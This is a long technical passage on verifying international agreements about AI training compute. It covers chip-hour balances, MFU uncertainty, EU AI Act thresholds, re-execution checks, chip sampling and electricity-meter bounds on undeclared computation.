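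Most of the uncertainty comes from the declared jobs. Miscounting the chips by one changes the capacity by only 720 chip-hours, but a 10 per cent overestimate of what the verified jobs needed would hide 62,400 chip-hours, considerably more than the remainder. The size of this error depends on how well the inspector can convert a job's operations into chip-hours.

The inspector also has to verify the idle time. If the only evidence for it is the operator's record, another 45,600 chip-hours might have gone to an undeclared job, which raises the possible total to 81,600. Even a power meter can mislead the inspector if nobody has checked the chips. Suppose the operator has moved 50 chips to another site, left replicas in the racks and recorded them as idle. The replicas draw no power, which seems to confirm the record, and the chip-hour balance closes while the real chips run elsewhere. The inspector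 therefore has to verify the chip count before using it to calculate capacity.

### Why not account for data, staff or water?

Training a large model also requires data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and often water. Baker and colleagues compare these resources by two properties that make accounting less intrusive. One is specialisation, the extent to which a resource is used only for large-scale AI. The other is physical footprint, since a bulky resource is harder to hide.

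High-end AI chips are specialised and take up a meaningful amount of space. Algorithms for large-scale AI are also fairly specialised, but they take up almost no space. Training data also takes up almost no space, and developers of small models use similar data. AI researchers have other work and interests, and many more people could acquire their skills. An inspector accounting for their time would have to examine a lot of activity unrelated to a forbidden training run.

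AI computing uses a lot of electricity, but so do many other activities. Big AI data centres stand out because they draw a lot of power in a small area and often have their own substations, but an operator could make them less noticeable by spreading the chips out. Water is the least suitable quantity because its use depends on the cooling system. Data centres with evaporative cooling use roughly 1,800 to 2,900 litres per megawatt-hour, while those with chillers can do without it.

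Data and algorithms are also harder to account for in a balance because they can be stolen by copying. Copying a dataset leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory of files would show nothing missing, whereas stealing a can of plutonium reduces the stock.

### Sites outside the balance

The balance covers only known sites, so undeclared clusters must be ruled out separately from undeclared uses of declared clusters. To rule out undeclared clusters, Baker and colleagues propose tracing chip custody, running whistleblower programmes, interviewing staff and using national intelligence, with satellite images as a supplement.

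*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and an operator can use distributed training to split the work among many of them. Chips come through a narrow supply chain that states can monitor. In effect, the chip account would cover a whole country or the whole world. The number of chips produced minus the number retired should equal the number at declared sites and in transit. A shortfall would suggest an undeclared site but would not reveal its location.

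Such an account would be much less exact than a count at one site. Chips pass from the designer to server builders, distributors and numerous resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the documents for every chip. Even a small gap would matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If 1 per cent of them were missing, that would be about 40,000 chips. If they were H100s, they could together perform 10^26 operations in about 135 days at the utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the gap could be narrowed by estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to trusted servers at known locations.

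Because a violator will look for the weakest part of the system, Baker and colleagues reason that the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance for the task inspectors perform worst, so a more accurate balance at declared sites adds little if a secret site would go unnoticed. A violator could also split a forbidden job, running half of it during unaccounted hours at declared sites and half on hidden chips. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold for each inspection task at half the amount the agreement forbids.

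## Can declared training compute be checked against chip-hours?

The largest entry in the monthly balance of the 1,000-chip site was a training run of 360,000 chip-hours. Compute thresholds are set in operations, so a declaration under one would give the run's size in operations, and the inspector would have to convert that figure into chip-hours to enter it in the balance. The result depends on how efficiently the chips worked, which the operator knows much better than the inspector.

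### Two estimates of one training run

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak rate × training time × utilisation

The other starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Hence

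operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This holds for a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, can serve as an example. Erben and colleagues put the model-based estimate at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens:

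6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25

A more detailed count, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

For the hardware estimate, Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak rate of about 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit numbers. Suppose the training took 70 days at a utilisation of 40 per cent (both figures are assumptions). Seventy days are about 6.05 million seconds, so the estimate is

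16,384 × 10^15 × (6.05 × 10^6) × 0.4 = 4.0 × 10^25

The two estimates agree well only because of the assumptions behind them. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, which over the same 70 days would give estimates from 2.0 × 10^25 to 5.9 × 10^25. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but not the utilisation could estimate the training compute only to within a factor of three.

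The operator could report its model FLOP utilisation (MFU), but this would not make the check independent. Developers usually calculate MFU from the number of tokens the chips process per second and the operations each token needs. Multiplying that MFU by the chips' peak rate and the training time gives the model-based estimate again. The two figures would agree even if the operator had invented the number of tokens.

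### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of operations), the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation.

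Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator ask for both estimates and compare them. They report that the two typically agree and differ by a factor of 2 at most. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance. For gaps between these limits, the regulator could ask the provider to justify its figures.

A factor of 10 leaves a lot of room for misreporting, especially because they also recommend using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. A harmonic mean is always less than twice the smaller number. Suppose a provider trains a model of Llama's size, truthfully reports a hardware-based estimate of 4 × 10^25 operations, and falsely reports a model-based estimate of 0.5 × 10^25. The estimates differ by a factor of 8, which is not yet evidence of non-compliance, and their harmonic mean is 0.89 × 10^25, below the threshold. A sensible regulator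 would ask questions, but using the larger estimate would be safer.

A provider that used 1.8 × 10^25 operations could lower both estimates to 0.9 × 10^25 by reporting half the tokens and half the training days. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing reports cannot detect such fraud, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware. The MUF has the same weakness when an inspector calculates it entirely from the operator's records.

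The threshold figure also leaves out work that a balance has to include. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding failed experiments, discarded branches of a training run and the production of reusable synthetic data. This is reasonable for judging how capable the final model might be, but that work still used chip time. A balance therefore needs a separate declaration for each job, including failed ones.

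### Converting operations into chip-hours

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do compute accounting with external sensors, and the first relies on chip-hours. The inspector counts the hours during which the chips were active, verifies the number of operations in the declared jobs, and calculates

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

To keep the estimate for declared jobs on the low side, they recommend assuming a high MFU.

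Suppose the 1,000 chips are Nvidia A100s, with a peak of 1.12 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour, and the training run reached an MFU of 40 per cent. The run then performed 1.62 × 10^23 operations in its 360,000 chip-hours. If the inspector assumes an MFU of 50 per cent, he will calculate that the run needed only 288,000 chip-hours. Adding the other 72,000 to the 36,000 already unaccounted for raises the total from 5 to 15 per cent of the site's capacity, even though the operator is honest.

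| Actual MFU of the honest run | Chip-hours explained at an assumed 50% | Apparent shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360,000 | 0 |
| 40% | 288,000 | 72,000 |
| 30% | 216,000 | 144,000 |
| 20% | 144,000 | 216,000 |

An inspector who wants to avoid such false alarms could assume an MFU of 30 per cent instead. But an operator that can reach 50 per cent would then need only 216,000 chip-hours for a run that the inspector credits with 360,000, and could use the other 144,000 for an undeclared job. An honest site with an MFU of 30 per cent would have the same number of active chip-hours and the same verified operations, so no alarm threshold could distinguish the two sites.

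The hidden job would be small at a site with 1,000 A100s, but the same share of capacity at a site with 100,000 H100s would be 14.4 million chip-hours a month. At an MFU of 50 per cent, that is enough for 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU threshold.

An error in the assumed MFU is systematic, since it affects every job of the same kind. It is worse than an ordinary calibration error because the operator knows the actual MFU and can choose it.

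Baker and colleagues propose reducing the uncertainty by basing the assumed MFU on what similar jobs and clusters have achieved, supplemented by theoretical models. The inspector could also help an inefficient operator reach the assumed figure, possibly with financial compensation. This would mean sharing technology with a rival, but Baker and colleagues expect the transfer to be limited because training runs already commonly reach an MFU of around 50 per cent.

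That reassurance applies only to training. Chips that serve users may run at lower throughput to keep response times short, so the inspector needs a separate conversion rate for them. If the site's 212,400 chip-hours of service had an MFU of 10 per cent and the inspector assumed 50 per cent, about 170,000 of those chip-hours would appear unexplained.

The peak rate can also be wrong. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an inspector who cannot tell which format a job used has to assume the faster one. This halves the chip-hours that the job accounts for. Baker and colleagues also warn that a chip manufacturer might collude with the operator by understating the peak rate, and suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips or scanning their internal layout.

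### Repeated and invented operations

In the earlier example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the declared total is 10^25 operations, but the chips execute 1.5 × 10^25 because some calculations are repeated. The chip-hours balance if the inspector converts the declared operations to chip-hours at the run's actual MFU of 40 per cent, but an inspector who counts all executed operations will find that a third of them are missing from the declaration.

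Another operator could store its intermediate results, execute only 10^25 operations for the declared run, use the other 0.5 × 10^25 for something forbidden, and claim that they were repeats. Baker and colleagues propose limiting the ratio of executed to needed operations. In this example the ratio is 1.5. The strictest limit, 1, would forbid repeats but make training considerably less efficient. Serving a finished model normally involves no such repeats, so the limit would cause little loss of efficiency there.

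An operator could also exaggerate how many operations a job needed. Baker and colleagues consider three methods:

- It declares the same job, or nearly the same job, more often than it ran it. The inspector can look for duplicates and insist that the operator reuse stored results where that is reasonable.
- It adds useless calculations to the declared program but never executes them. The inspector has to find them in the code, which Baker and colleagues consider the hardest of the three problems.
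- It declares that a large model answered users' questions when a cheaper calculation could have predicted the answers. The inspector can require the large model's intermediate results as well.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers a way to avoid this calculation for some chips. The operator would connect them in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A group could answer text queries but could not exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run, so the inspector would not need to know its MFU. But the limits might prevent permitted uses that involve images or video, and they might become less effective if new training methods need less communication.

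### Re-running parts of a job

The conversion assumes that the declared job took place. Repeating the whole job would show whether it did, but would use as much compute as the original. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts a method that needs less compute, Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to prove ownership of a model.

During training, the operator regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the model's parameters. It also keeps the settings, the random seed and the training data in the order it was used. The inspector later chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps from the first of each pair to the second, and compares the result with the saved second checkpoint. Even an honest run will not repeat exactly because of small rounding differences, so the inspector accepts any result within a set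 distance of the saved one.

The operator would probably not hand over its data and model, so in Shavit's design it first provides only hashes, short digital fingerprints that commit it to particular files without revealing them. It later loads the files onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports only whether the operator passed.

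An operator might try to forge the record by reporting one long run as several short ones, passing off the parameters produced by each run as the random starting values of the next. Shavit would require starting values to come from a known random-number generator with a short seed, which the inspector can check. Putting the training data in a random order rules out forgeries that depend on arranging the data carefully, but this does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates new training data as it learns. Erben and colleagues note that reinforcement learning took a significant share of the compute for one of DeepSeek's models.

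Shavit also allows for an operator willing to use more compute on a forgery than the original run required. Baker and colleagues reply that compute accounting limits how much the operator can use. The balance therefore relies on re-execution to verify jobs, while re-execution relies on the balance to rule out compute-heavy forgeries. The combination works if a forgery requires more compute than is unaccounted for, which is 36,000 chip-hours in the example. But the existing checks are heuristic, and nobody has proved how much compute a successful forgery requires.

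### How many job records must the inspector check?

The formula for sampling plutonium containers, n = N(1 − beta^(1/r)), also applies to job records. The declared jobs at the 1,000-chip site add up to 624,000 chip-hours. Suppose the inspector wants a 95 per cent chance of detecting 36,000 chip-hours of undeclared work the operator has hidden with invented records. The operator divides all its records into equal segments that the inspector can re-execute separately.

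| Size of a segment | Segments in total | Segments the operator must invent | Checks needed | Share of declared work to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 chip-hours | 208 | 12 | 46 | 22% |
| 600 chip-hours | 1,040 | 60 | 51 | 4.9% |
| 100 chip-hours | 6,240 | 360 | 52 | 0.8% |

Using smaller segments hardly changes the number of checks, but it reduces the computation each check takes. A plutonium inspector has less freedom to choose the size of the containers. But smaller segments require more checkpoints, and Shavit notes that each checkpoint may take up terabytes. He argues that operators would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent, which favours small segments if operators can afford the storage.

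The table assumes that an invented segment always fails the check, that the operator doesn't know the sample in advance, and that the operator has to invent many segments. Baker and colleagues describe a forgery that joins pieces of different genuine jobs and presents them as one run. Each piece reproduces correctly, and only the few segments at the joins are false. If only one segment is false, the inspector has to check nearly all the segments, as with a single altered container record. The better defence is to run a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the parameters.

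The table also doesn't cover an operator who slightly overstates the chip-hours of every job. Overstating each segment by about 6 per cent would hide the same 36,000 chip-hours, and every segment would still reproduce the recorded result. To detect this, the inspector would have to time the re-execution of the segments and compare it with the declared time. This raises the efficiency problem again, because the trusted cluster may be faster or slower than the operator's.

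### Sampling chips for traces of a forbidden run

Shavit's main proposal is to inspect a random sample of chips, which does not require a complete balance. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly stop the chip and copy the part of the model in the chip's memory. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip or a trusted server would store the copy's hash. Inspectors would later examine the sampled chips and ask the operator for a training transcript that explains each stored hash. If the transcript check works, one sampled chip from a forbidden run would be enough to expose the run.

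The number of inspections depends on how many chips took part in the run. Take a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 at peak performs about 8.6 × 10^19 a day, so the run needs about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. If the operator owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen one has a 0.314 per cent chance of having taken part. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance that a participating chip has stored at least one within a 30-day monitoring period is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. Each inspection therefore finds evidence with probability

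q = 0.00314 × 0.95 = 0.00298

and a 90 per cent chance of detection requires

log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − q) ≈ 771 inspections a year

or about 64 a month. The same calculation for other runs gives Shavit's figures below.

| Operations in the run | H100s needed for one year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
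| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The guarantee applies to runs at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before the run crosses the threshold is not evidence of a violation. An inspector can correct for this by planning for half the threshold.

An operator gains little by changing the schedule. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for up to 100 times as long lowers the detection probability by less than 5 per cent, and that spreading the run over more chips only raises it. Inefficiency also makes detection easier. The calculation assumes that chips run at their peak rate. At an MFU of 40 per cent, the run would need 785 chips instead of 314, so about 310 inspections a year would be enough. In the chip-hour balance, by contrast, uncertainty about efficiency makes undeclared compute easier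 to hide.

Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching runs of about 10^25 operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the stock of chips, and given how many Nvidia ships each year, it may now be considerably higher.

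The scheme also needs chips with secure firmware, which many chips already sold lack. The firmware would have to locate the model in the chip's memory, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt for now, and the inspector could draw no conclusions about them.

### What researchers have built and tested

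Re-execution has advanced further than the snapshot firmware. Baker and colleagues report that, in 2023 experiments by Choi and colleagues, random variation between honest repeats was small compared with the signs of cheating in some training runs. Baker and colleagues describe these tests as limited, and researchers had already found ways to fool the original Proof-of-Learning checks.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a spot-check that limits storage and makes the trainer commit to its checkpoints before it can know which segments will be re-executed. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the trainer records a single hash of all the epoch's checkpoints on a shared ledger. A random value that did not exist when the trainer recorded the hash, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, then determines which segments to re-execute. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes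 the rest, so it never has to store more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments chosen so far.

If training could be repeated exactly, the inspector could compare results without allowing for rounding differences, but *OVIG* (2026) considers this difficult in training systems optimised for speed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* reports that a system named Verde has produced identical results when running finished models on several types of Nvidia chip, by fixing the order of calculations. A zero-knowledge proof would instead show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but *OVIG* finds current versions too costly for routine training of large models.

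*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes extending re-execution beyond training. Devices on the network cables would record hashes of all data entering and leaving a group of chips. Inspectors could later demand the data behind a random selection of these hashes and repeat the computation. The device that repeats it would not receive the operator's claimed result, so it could not copy that result. The draft argues for this much detail because a correct total for training compute would not reveal whether someone was using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose.

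## How much undeclared computation could an electricity meter miss?

The second method of compute accounting that Baker and colleagues describe replaces the assumed MFU with a measurement. The inspector meters the electricity that the AI chips use and converts it into operations:

operations = energy used × operations per joule

The number of operations per joule can change from moment to moment, so strictly the inspector multiplies power by that number at each instant and adds up the results. The declared jobs then have to account for this total number of operations. The total also includes repeated calculations, so the inspector allows for them by multiplying each job's needed operations by an allowed ratio of executed to needed operations.

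The weak point is the conversion rate, which depends on how the operator runs the job.

### Why the energy per operation varies

A chip uses energy when its transistors switch, because each switch charges or discharges a tiny capacitance. Kimpson and colleagues write the energy per operation, r, as

r = a × (C / N) × V²

Here C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, a is the share of it that switches each clock cycle, N is the number of operations the chip completes per cycle, and V is the supply voltage. The operator controls all of these to some extent.

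To find out how much r varies, they multiplied matrices on an Nvidia A100 in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data. The last row of the table is an estimate from the physics of such chips, because they could not set the clock speed on the computing cluster.

| Factor | Why it changes the energy per operation | Highest cost divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Shorter numbers need less circuitry, and the chip processes more of them per cycle | 13.5 |
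| Data values | Bits that stay the same from one number to the next cause little switching | 1.9 |
| Memory traffic | Fetching data from more distant memory uses more circuitry | 1.04 |
| Voltage | The energy of each switch grows with the square of the voltage | about 1.5 (estimate) |

Clock speed does not appear in the formula because a chip that runs twice as fast also completes twice as many operations. It matters indirectly, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage. Memory traffic had little effect here because multiplying large matrices takes a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in work with less arithmetic per number fetched.

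Operations on 8-bit integers that were all zero used the least energy, 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. Operations on 32-bit numbers chosen to switch as many bits as possible used the most, 19.5 picojoules each. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from 1.8 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations.

Other experiments support the finding that a chip's power use depends on the data values it processes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews measurements by Bhalachandra and colleagues, who multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100, once with fixed values and once with random ones. With random values, the chip drew 67 per cent more power and ran about 4 per cent slower, so each operation took roughly 74 per cent more energy. Gregersen and colleagues found that changing the data changed an A100's power draw by nearly 40 per cent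 while the running time stayed the same.

Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to model the energy per operation quite accurately for any given workload. But the inspector doesn't know the workload, and might obtain only a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was answering queries. The operator would then show results that match one option, but could still hide some computation. Suppose that for the same energy one server can perform 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server can perform 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could declare 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually perform 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. Baker and colleagues suggest ruling out such claims by accepting only combinations that use the servers efficiently.

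### From a power reading to a range of possible work

Kimpson and colleagues start from the power a chip draws at any moment:

power = r × F + P₀

F is the rate of all operations the chip executes, including repeats. P₀ is the overhead, the power that does not depend on the calculations, such as cooling and leakage through idle transistors. A low r with a high F can give the same power as a high r with a low F, so the inspector cannot recover F from the reading. The inspector can, however, calculate the largest amount of undeclared work consistent with it.

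The estimates in this section assume that the meter is trustworthy and, for simplicity, free of error, and that the declared job really ran. The second assumption is substantial, and other methods, such as re-execution, would have to check it. If the operator had invented part of the declared job, the energy set aside for that part could also be used for undeclared work. The operator can choose everything else, including the data, the chip's clock speed and idle state, and how to divide the chip's time between declared and covert work.

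The calculation needs the following quantities. The A100 figures assume that the inspector has confirmed that the declared job used 16-bit numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Declared operations, as a share of the most the chip could perform in the declared format | The operator chooses |
| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
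| r_cov | Lowest extra energy per covert operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔP₀ | Highest overhead minus lowest overhead | 41.2 watts |
| F_max | Peak rate in the declared format | 312 trillion operations per second |
| g | Peak rate of the covert format divided by F_max | 2, for covert 8-bit work |

The inspector raises an alarm only if the energy exceeds the most an honest operator could have used, which is the declared work at r_hi plus the highest overhead. A dishonest operator runs the declared work at r_lo, keeps the overhead as low as possible, and spends the difference on covert operations. As a share of the chip's capacity, the covert work that fits within this energy is at most

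energy limit = h × (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + ΔP₀ / (r_cov × F_max)

The covert work also has to fit into the time that the declared job leaves free. The declared job takes up at least a share h of the period, so

capacity limit = g × (1 − h)

The bound is the smaller of the two.

Suppose an operator declares 4.5 × 10^17 operations in an hour, 40 per cent of an A100's capacity. At 2.19 picojoules each, these operations use 273 watt-hours. With 101 watt-hours of overhead, the inspector has to accept any reading up to 374 watt-hours. If the operator uses the settings that use the least energy, the declared work takes 137 watt-hours and the overhead 60. That leaves 177 watt-hours, enough for 1.25 × 10^18 covert operations at 0.51 picojoules each, or 1.11 times the chip's hourly capacity in the declared format. The chip could run covert operations at twice the declared format's speed for the remaining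 60 per cent of the hour, which gives a capacity limit of 1.2. Energy is therefore the tighter constraint, and the bound is 1.11.

| Declared utilisation, h | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 1.54 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.97 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

Declaring more work lets the operator attribute more energy to it but leaves less time for undeclared work. In the worst case, at a utilisation of 42 per cent, the meter could miss undeclared computation equal to 1.16 times the declared capacity. The ratio can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

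A utilisation of 42 per cent is ordinary for a training run, which makes the inspector's task harder. But the other 58 per cent includes waiting time, so the operator could use all of it for something else only by running the declared job at peak speed and then stopping. The bound assumes the operator can do this, although the declared kernels (the small programs that run on the chip) reached only 79 per cent of peak in the experiments. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues measured for both formats, the worst case would be 0.91.

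An honest operator never triggers the alarm if the limits on r and P₀ are right. A lower threshold would catch more covert work, but an honest operator whose data happened to take a lot of energy to process would then trigger the alarm in every period, much like a plutonium plant with a calibration fault.

### How they measured the A100

The two figures for declared work are the extremes of the 16-bit combinations in the matrix experiment.

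For the overhead, they measured an A100 doing no calculations in five states. A cold chip that had not started any program drew 62.9 watts, and a chip that had just finished heavy work drew 96.2 watts. They widened this range by 5 per cent at each end to allow for sensor error.

Covert work needed a different experiment, because dividing a chip's total energy by its operations would overstate the energy used by covert work by including the idle power that the chip draws anyway. The experiment used a fixed ten-second window, with declared work keeping the chip busy for 30 per cent of it and increasing numbers of covert multiplications added in the rest. Energy rose linearly, by 0.53 picojoules for each 8-bit operation and 0.77 for each 16-bit one. The bound uses the lower confidence limits, 0.51 and 0.76.

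The figure of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because a single schedule might not be able to combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy covert work. To test how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs on another A100. Both runs performed the same declared operations, but in one the declared data used a lot of energy, while in the other they used little and covert work made up the difference. The run with covert work passed if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the average of the other run. The largest amount of covert work that passed was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, at a declared utilisation of about 22 per cent, for which the formula gives 0.72. The true worst case for this chip and this meter therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

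The figure of 1.16 also overstates how much useful computation an operator could hide, because the covert operations that used 0.51 picojoules each were multiplications of zeros, which achieve nothing. Kimpson and colleagues also measured useful 8-bit work, using a layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, that processed real text. It took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Using this value in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the worst case from 1.16 to about 0.40.

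The low figure for declared work also comes from zeros, and nobody can train a useful model on those. In a separate 16-bit comparison, random numbers meant to resemble the data in a real model used about as much energy as the most energy-intensive pattern. Genuine declared work therefore probably uses energy near the top of the range, which would leave the operator less to spare. However, matrices with half their entries set to zero used less energy, and some legitimate models have this structure, so the inspector could not assume the top figure.

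Other gaps in the measurements make the inspector's task look easier than it would be. The experiments left out the effect of voltage, and an operator who is free to set the clock speed could widen the range for declared work and perhaps reduce the energy used by covert work. The experiments also relied on the chip's own energy counter, whereas an inspector's meter on the power cable would include conversion losses and some cooling, which would widen the range for the overhead. All the ranges come from a single chip model that is several generations old.

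### Why a better meter or a longer watch does not help

With plutonium, better instruments reduce sigma and therefore the smallest loss an inspector can detect. The electricity bound of 1.16, however, already assumes an almost perfect meter. Meter error enters it only through the 5 per cent allowance on the overhead. That allowance accounts for 7.9 of the 41.2 watts, and removing it would lower the bound to 1.13.

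Metering for longer reduces random error, but not the uncertainty about how much energy each operation takes. Suppose a meter takes a reading every minute, each with an independent random error of 5 per cent. Over 30 days, or 43,200 readings, the error in the total falls to about 0.02 per cent. The inspector then knows almost exactly how much energy the chip used, but still doesn't know whether each declared operation took 1.10 or 2.19 picojoules. The spare energy and the chip's capacity both grow in proportion to the length of the period, so the share of capacity that could be hidden stays the same. The number of operations that could be hidden grows from at most 1.3 × 10^18 in an hour to at most 9.4 × 10^20 in 30 days.

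Like an error in the assumed MFU, this uncertainty is systematic and under the operator's control. Recalibration cannot remove it because r itself differs between jobs.

The total energy also doesn't capture how power changes from second to second. Real chips cannot vary their power arbitrarily, so the pattern of the current may contain further evidence, but it is better for identifying the kind of work a chip did than for measuring the amount.

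### What further information would help?

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far the bound falls as the inspector learns or assumes more. Each row below also includes the knowledge and assumptions from the rows above it. The last column gives the bound in hours of work at peak rate, for one A100 over a 30-day month (720 hours).

| What the inspector adds | Worst-case bound | Equivalent hours per month |
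|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the declared job used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 | 835 |
| Re-executes the declared job at the operator's clock speed | 0.34 | 245 |
| Assumes that covert work costs at least as much as the measured language-model layer | 0.071 | 51 |
| Assumes the overhead of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 | 42 |

In re-execution, the inspector runs the declared job with its actual data and measures the energy used. This reduces the uncertainty from the range of 1.10 to 2.19 to the difference between the inspector's chips and the operator's. Three further A100s gave results within 2 to 3 per cent of the first. Kimpson and colleagues allow for a difference of 0.05 picojoules, which gives the bound of 0.34. If the inspector used another manufacturer's chips and the difference were 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be 0.54. Even if the chips matched perfectly, the bound would be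 about 0.26, because the overhead would still be uncertain.

All of this requires the inspector to know the operator's clock speed. An inspector who re-executes the job at one speed cannot tell how much energy it took at another, and the estimated factor of 1.5 for voltage would bring the bound back to about 1. The chip could report its own clock speed in a form the operator cannot forge, the site could lock the speed, or an antenna near the rack might detect it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these methods is ready for use. For now, re-execution would barely improve this bound for an inspector with a meter and a trusted cluster, although it would still be needed to show that the declared job ran.

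The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes instead from an assumption about how much energy the covert work uses per operation; the inspector has measured nothing new. Kimpson and colleagues tested only two configurations of one model layer and do not claim that all useful computation uses that much energy. If somebody found useful work that took half the energy per operation, the bound would nearly double.

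They suggest that an inspector worried about secret training could instead assume the covert job uses 16-bit numbers. They argue that nobody could train a frontier model with 8-bit integers. Under this assumption, each covert operation uses at least 0.76 picojoules and runs no faster than a declared one. This lowers the first bound from 1.16 to 0.66, and the one with re-execution from 0.34 to 0.23. On newer chips, an inspector would also have to consider 8-bit floating-point formats, which the A100 does not have.

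The bound falls only slightly, from 0.071 to 0.059, and most of what remains comes from the overhead. If the inspector could measure the overhead on site through a trusted channel, the bound would fall to 0.030. The meter's accuracy matters much only once the overhead is measured this way.

A meter is much better at checking whether a chip was idle. With no declared work, the operator can hide only as much computation as fits within the uncertainty about the overhead. That is 26 per cent of capacity if covert work uses 0.51 picojoules per operation, but only about 5 per cent if it uses 2.53. The monthly balance of the 1,000-chip site included 45,600 hours of verified idle time, and meter readings would be reasonable evidence for most of those hours.

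### Does utilisation predict power on other chips?

Engineers who plan data centres want to predict electricity use from the work they expect to run, and several recent studies have measured how well they can. An inspector has to infer the work from the electricity use, and the operator may be trying to mislead the inspector.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, did almost 3,000 training runs on six chip models from Nvidia and AMD. On each model, power rose roughly linearly with MFU. Predicting power from a single line per chip model gave an average error of about 10 per cent. Using a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of texts the chip processes at once) reduced the average error to about 1 per cent, close to the variation between repeats of the same run.

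These errors grow when an inspector estimates computation from power instead of power from computation. On the A100, each additional percentage point of MFU added 4.49 watts, and the single line had an average error of 11 per cent. At the largest batch size, the chip drew 307 watts at an MFU of 28 per cent. An 11 per cent error in that power is 34 watts, equivalent to 7.5 percentage points of MFU, or more than a quarter of the work the chip was doing. A 1 per cent error would be equivalent to less than one percentage point, but the inspector would need to know the format and batch size to get an error that small.

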